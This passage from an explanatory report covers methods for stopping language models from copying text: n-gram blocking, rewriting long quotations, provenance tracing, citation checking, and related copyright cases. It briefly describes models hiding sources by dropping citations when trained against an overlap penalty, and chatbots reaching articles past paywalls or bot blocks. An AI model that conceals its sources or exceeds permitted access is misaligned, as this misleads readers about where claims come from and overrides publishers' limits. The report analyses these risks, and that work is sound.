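| The medicine worked in mice but did nothing for human subjects (Blood Pressure Trial Final Report) | 0.29 | 3 words | Yes |
| The medicine worked in mice but did nothing for human subjects | 0.11 | 3 words | No |

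A search for long exact matches would find the quotation and miss both paraphrases, but only the uncited paraphrase leaves the reader without a source. A model can also hide its source by copying the sentence word for word without quotation marks or a citation.

An overlap penalty could also discourage citations more directly, because the document's title is itself text from the prompt. Dropping the title from the paraphrase lowers the overlap by about 0.17, which raises the reward by about 0.05 at a β of 0.3. Unless the grader gives credit for citations, training would favour the uncited version. This prediction rests only on arithmetic, and nobody seems to have checked whether it happens in training. A short marker such as "[2]" would add less overlap than a full title, and a developer could also exempt citations from the penalty.

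### Filters on word-for-word text

Developers first tried to stop models from reproducing their training data by blocking exact wording. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter called MemFree for this purpose in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). MemFree is a form of n-gram blocking that takes its forbidden n-grams from the training data instead of the text so far.

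The list of n-grams can be very large, so MemFree stores it in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed n-gram but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. For an 800-gigabyte training set, a filter covering the most frequently repeated 10-grams took up 1.6 gigabytes.

MemFree made the models' outputs less similar to the memorised originals, but it still let through close paraphrases, including some that a person would recognise as copies. In the worst case, counting near-copies as well as exact ones doubled the share of passages that a model appeared to have memorised.

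*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) suggests why blocking exact copies still lets near copies through. In the Pythia models studied, only some of the tokens in a memorised passage depended on the opening words that triggered it. The models produced the rest by ordinary prediction, so blocking a few exact continuations leaves a model with most of what it needs to write something very similar.

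### Blocking the words of a supplied document

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoTaEval, a benchmark that is the closest test of a ban on copying from the prompt. It lists news articles and books that a model must not reproduce, though the model may still use the facts in them. In one set of tests, the researchers put a listed text in the prompt, as a retrieval system would, and used MemFree to block the text's n-grams. They compared this with instructing the model not to reproduce copyrighted text.

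To measure copying, they gave the model the beginning of an article and compared its continuation with the real one on eight measures of similarity. The "win rate" below is the chance that a method gives a less similar continuation than another method chosen at random. F1, the word-overlap score, compares the model's answers to questions about the articles with reference answers. The models are the chat versions of Llama 2:

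| Model and method | Win rate | F1, listed articles | F1, other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no intervention | 25.4% | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| 7B, instruction | 59.1% | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| 7B, n-gram block | 45.7% | 47.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B, no intervention | 15.9% | 59.5 | 62.4 |
| 70B, instruction | 28.4% | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| 70B, n-gram block | 62.8% | 51.4 | 60.1 |

The block reduced copying but lowered F1 on the listed articles by about seven points for the small model and eight for the large one. On other articles, F1 fell by about two points, which is within the margin of error. The block probably kept the models from using some names and phrases that the answers needed. Some of the loss may also come from correct answers that were worded differently from the reference answers.

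The penalties hurt summaries of book chapters much less. ROUGE-L scores fell from 15.3 to 14.7 for the small model and from 15.6 to 15.2 for the large one, again within the margin of error. A summary can usually be reworded without losing its meaning, but the answer to a factual question may be a name, which is hard to reword.

The instruction barely lowered F1, and with the small model it reduced copying more than the block did. Part of the instruction's effect came from refusals, which count as very dissimilar to the article. It was much less effective with the large model.

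Wei and colleagues also tested a method that penalises more than wording. Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, compares the model's logits with and without the listed article in the context:

new logit = (1 + α) · logit without the article − α · logit with the article

R-CAD lowers the score of every token that the article makes more likely, so it suppresses correct answers along with distinctive phrases. The researchers tested it on a model that they had trained to memorise the articles. Without R-CAD, the model's F1 on questions about the articles was 40.5. When R-CAD was applied and the software retrieved the right article every time, F1 fell to 5.7.

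CoTaEval doesn't measure whether answers name their sources. A well-cited paraphrase and an uncited one would get much the same score.

### Rewriting long quotations

A later system, BloomScrub, lets the model write freely and then removes long quotations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*. The software

1. uses a Bloom filter to find runs of text in the response that also occur in a protected collection;
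2. asks a language model to rewrite the response without any run longer than a set limit, such as 50 characters;
3. repeats both steps until no long run remains, or declines to answer if the rewriting keeps failing.

The table shows results on two sets of news articles. "Longest match" is the worst case among all the responses, and a language model rated faithfulness out of 5:

| Articles and method | Longest match, in characters | Faithfulness | F1 on questions |
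|---|---|---|---|
| NewsSpan, no intervention | 542 | 2.2 | 47.9% |
| NewsSpan, MemFree | 73 | 2.0 | 45.0% |
| NewsSpan, BloomScrub | 54 | 2.1 | 47.8% |
| NewsQA, no intervention | 314 | 2.8 | 27.7% |
| NewsQA, MemFree | 164 | 2.7 | 25.8% |
| NewsQA, BloomScrub | 50 | 2.5 | 27.7% |

BloomScrub removed long matches more thoroughly than MemFree and barely changed F1 on question answering, probably because short answers rarely contain a quotation long enough to trigger rewriting. The rewriting model can also leave a long name intact, which a strict block can't do. But the longer responses on NewsQA became somewhat less faithful, as reworded summaries often do.

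Software could put quotation marks around a long quotation and add a citation instead of rewriting it. BloomScrub's filter alone can't support this, because it records only that a run of text occurs somewhere in the collection, not in which document.

Some newer work aims to reduce similarity of meaning as well as wording. *SCOPE* (2025), another method tested on CoTaEval, mainly measures copying by comparing the meaning of the model's continuation with the original's. On that measure, an accurate paraphrase scores worse than an inaccurate one. The measure may be a reasonable guide to copyright risk when a model continues a novel, but using it as a training reward for answers based on documents would penalize faithfulness.

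### Tracing text by exact matches

OLMoTrace is a tool that shows users where parts of a model's answer also appear in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of these, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. After the model has answered, the software

1. finds every run of tokens in the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, and discards any run that lies inside a longer one;
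2. keeps the runs made up of the least common tokens, up to one run for every 20 tokens of the answer;
3. retrieves up to ten documents containing each run;
4. merges overlapping runs and combines passages from the same document;
5. ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer as a whole.

The search is fast because the software sorts the training text in advance by every possible starting point, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The search took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

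An exact match doesn't show that a document influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or citations for it. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool returned ten documents with the same wording, and the model could have learned the fact from any of them or from others.

Rewording makes even this limited kind of tracing harder. In the drug trial example, the quotation gives the tool a distinctive run of 13 words to match, while the longest run either paraphrase shares with the source is "in mice but", which must occur in many documents about drugs.

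*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar effect in code whose names had been changed. It scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the true source's position in the search results. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name, but scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than HST on passages longer than 15 tokens. Each changed name split a long match into short pieces that many documents shared, so the true source no longer came first. A full paraphrase of a news article changes far more than the names, so exact matching would presumably do even worse.

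Training that changes how much a model copies should also change how easily tools that search for long text matches can trace its answers. ParaPO trains models to prefer paraphrases to memorised passages, which would leave fewer long matches to find, while CopyPasteLLM trains them to copy from documents, which would leave more.

Software can still detect a close paraphrase if it compares meanings, as one of CoTaEval's eight measures does. But if a hundred news sites report the same fact, a similar meaning can't show which of them the model used. In retrieval-augmented generation, the developer can more simply record which documents went into the prompt. Rewording may then hide the source from outsiders, such as publishers and researchers, but not from the developer.

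### Are paraphrases harder for readers to check?

The best comparison of quoted and paraphrased answers comes from Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. For each of 480 questions, they had GPT-4 write an answer mostly from word-for-word quotations, then rewrite it in several ways. One version paraphrased the quotations without dropping anything, and another condensed them and drew conclusions from them. People then checked the citations, which in every version pointed to quotations from the same original set.

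Rewording did little harm to citation accuracy. In every version, 95–100% of citations supported at least one claim in the sentence they accompanied. But people needed over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, because they had to decide whether the new words meant the same thing as well as make sure that nothing was taken out of context.

Readers did, however, rate the condensed answers as considerably more useful than the quoted ones. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, for example, the quoted answer listed facts about both films and both directors, and readers had to work out the conclusion themselves. The condensed answer was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British.

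Citations were much less complete in systems that worked differently. In one, GPT-4 answered without any sources, and software then looked for supporting documents. Citations fully supported only 43.4% of its sentences. For Google's Gemini, with a feature that checks its answers against search results, the figure was 15.0%. It is hard to find good sources for an answer that the model didn't base on them, so the wording probably had little to do with these low figures.

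Worledge and colleagues collected the Gemini answers in August and September 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between quotation and paraphrase. The extra checking time is the result most likely to hold for newer models, because it depends more on the reader than on the model.

If so, a penalty on copying could make sources harder to use even when the model cites them correctly. A developer could reduce this problem by having the model collect exact quotations first, exempting the quotations from the penalty, and showing them next to the paraphrased answer.

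### Legal pressure to reword

Developers also have legal reasons to discourage copying. Copyright protects a publisher's wording but not the facts it reports. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that publishers could win their cases by showing that chatbots use their prose. Recent decisions suggest that rewording alone may not protect a developer.

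In November 2025, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss news publishers' claims against the AI company Cohere over what they call "substitutive summaries". Cohere had argued that its model puts facts from the articles into new and original sentences (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025). The judge found the claims plausible (Loeb & Loeb, *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, 2025), so the case can continue, but the ruling doesn't decide whether Cohere infringed. Another judge had earlier dismissed similar claims in a different case (Ross, *Court Rules AI News Summaries May Infringe Copyright*, 2025).

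Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the European Union's highest court, took a similar view in November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that he advised that chatbots may freely repeat facts from the news. But he said an answer can infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot got around a paywall or a block on bots to reach the article, or if the answer follows the article's way of telling the story so closely that readers no longer need the original. The opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule.

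An n-gram penalty does not match these legal tests well. It can push a model to replace words while keeping an article's structure and emphasis, and such rewriting may still infringe. It also discourages short, credited quotations.

Other legal claims give developers a reason to keep sources visible. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that publishers suing OpenAI can pursue the claim that it deliberately removed copyright management information, such as an author's name or a work's title. An answer that merely lacks a citation may not count as deliberate removal.

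The Hungarian case also shows that a visible source doesn't make an answer faithful. The publisher's main example was Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The user had named the website in the question, so the source was clear. But Rijo reports that the summary described a 25-by-15-metre pool that the article didn't mention. Szpunar thought the summary probably didn't infringe the publisher's rights.
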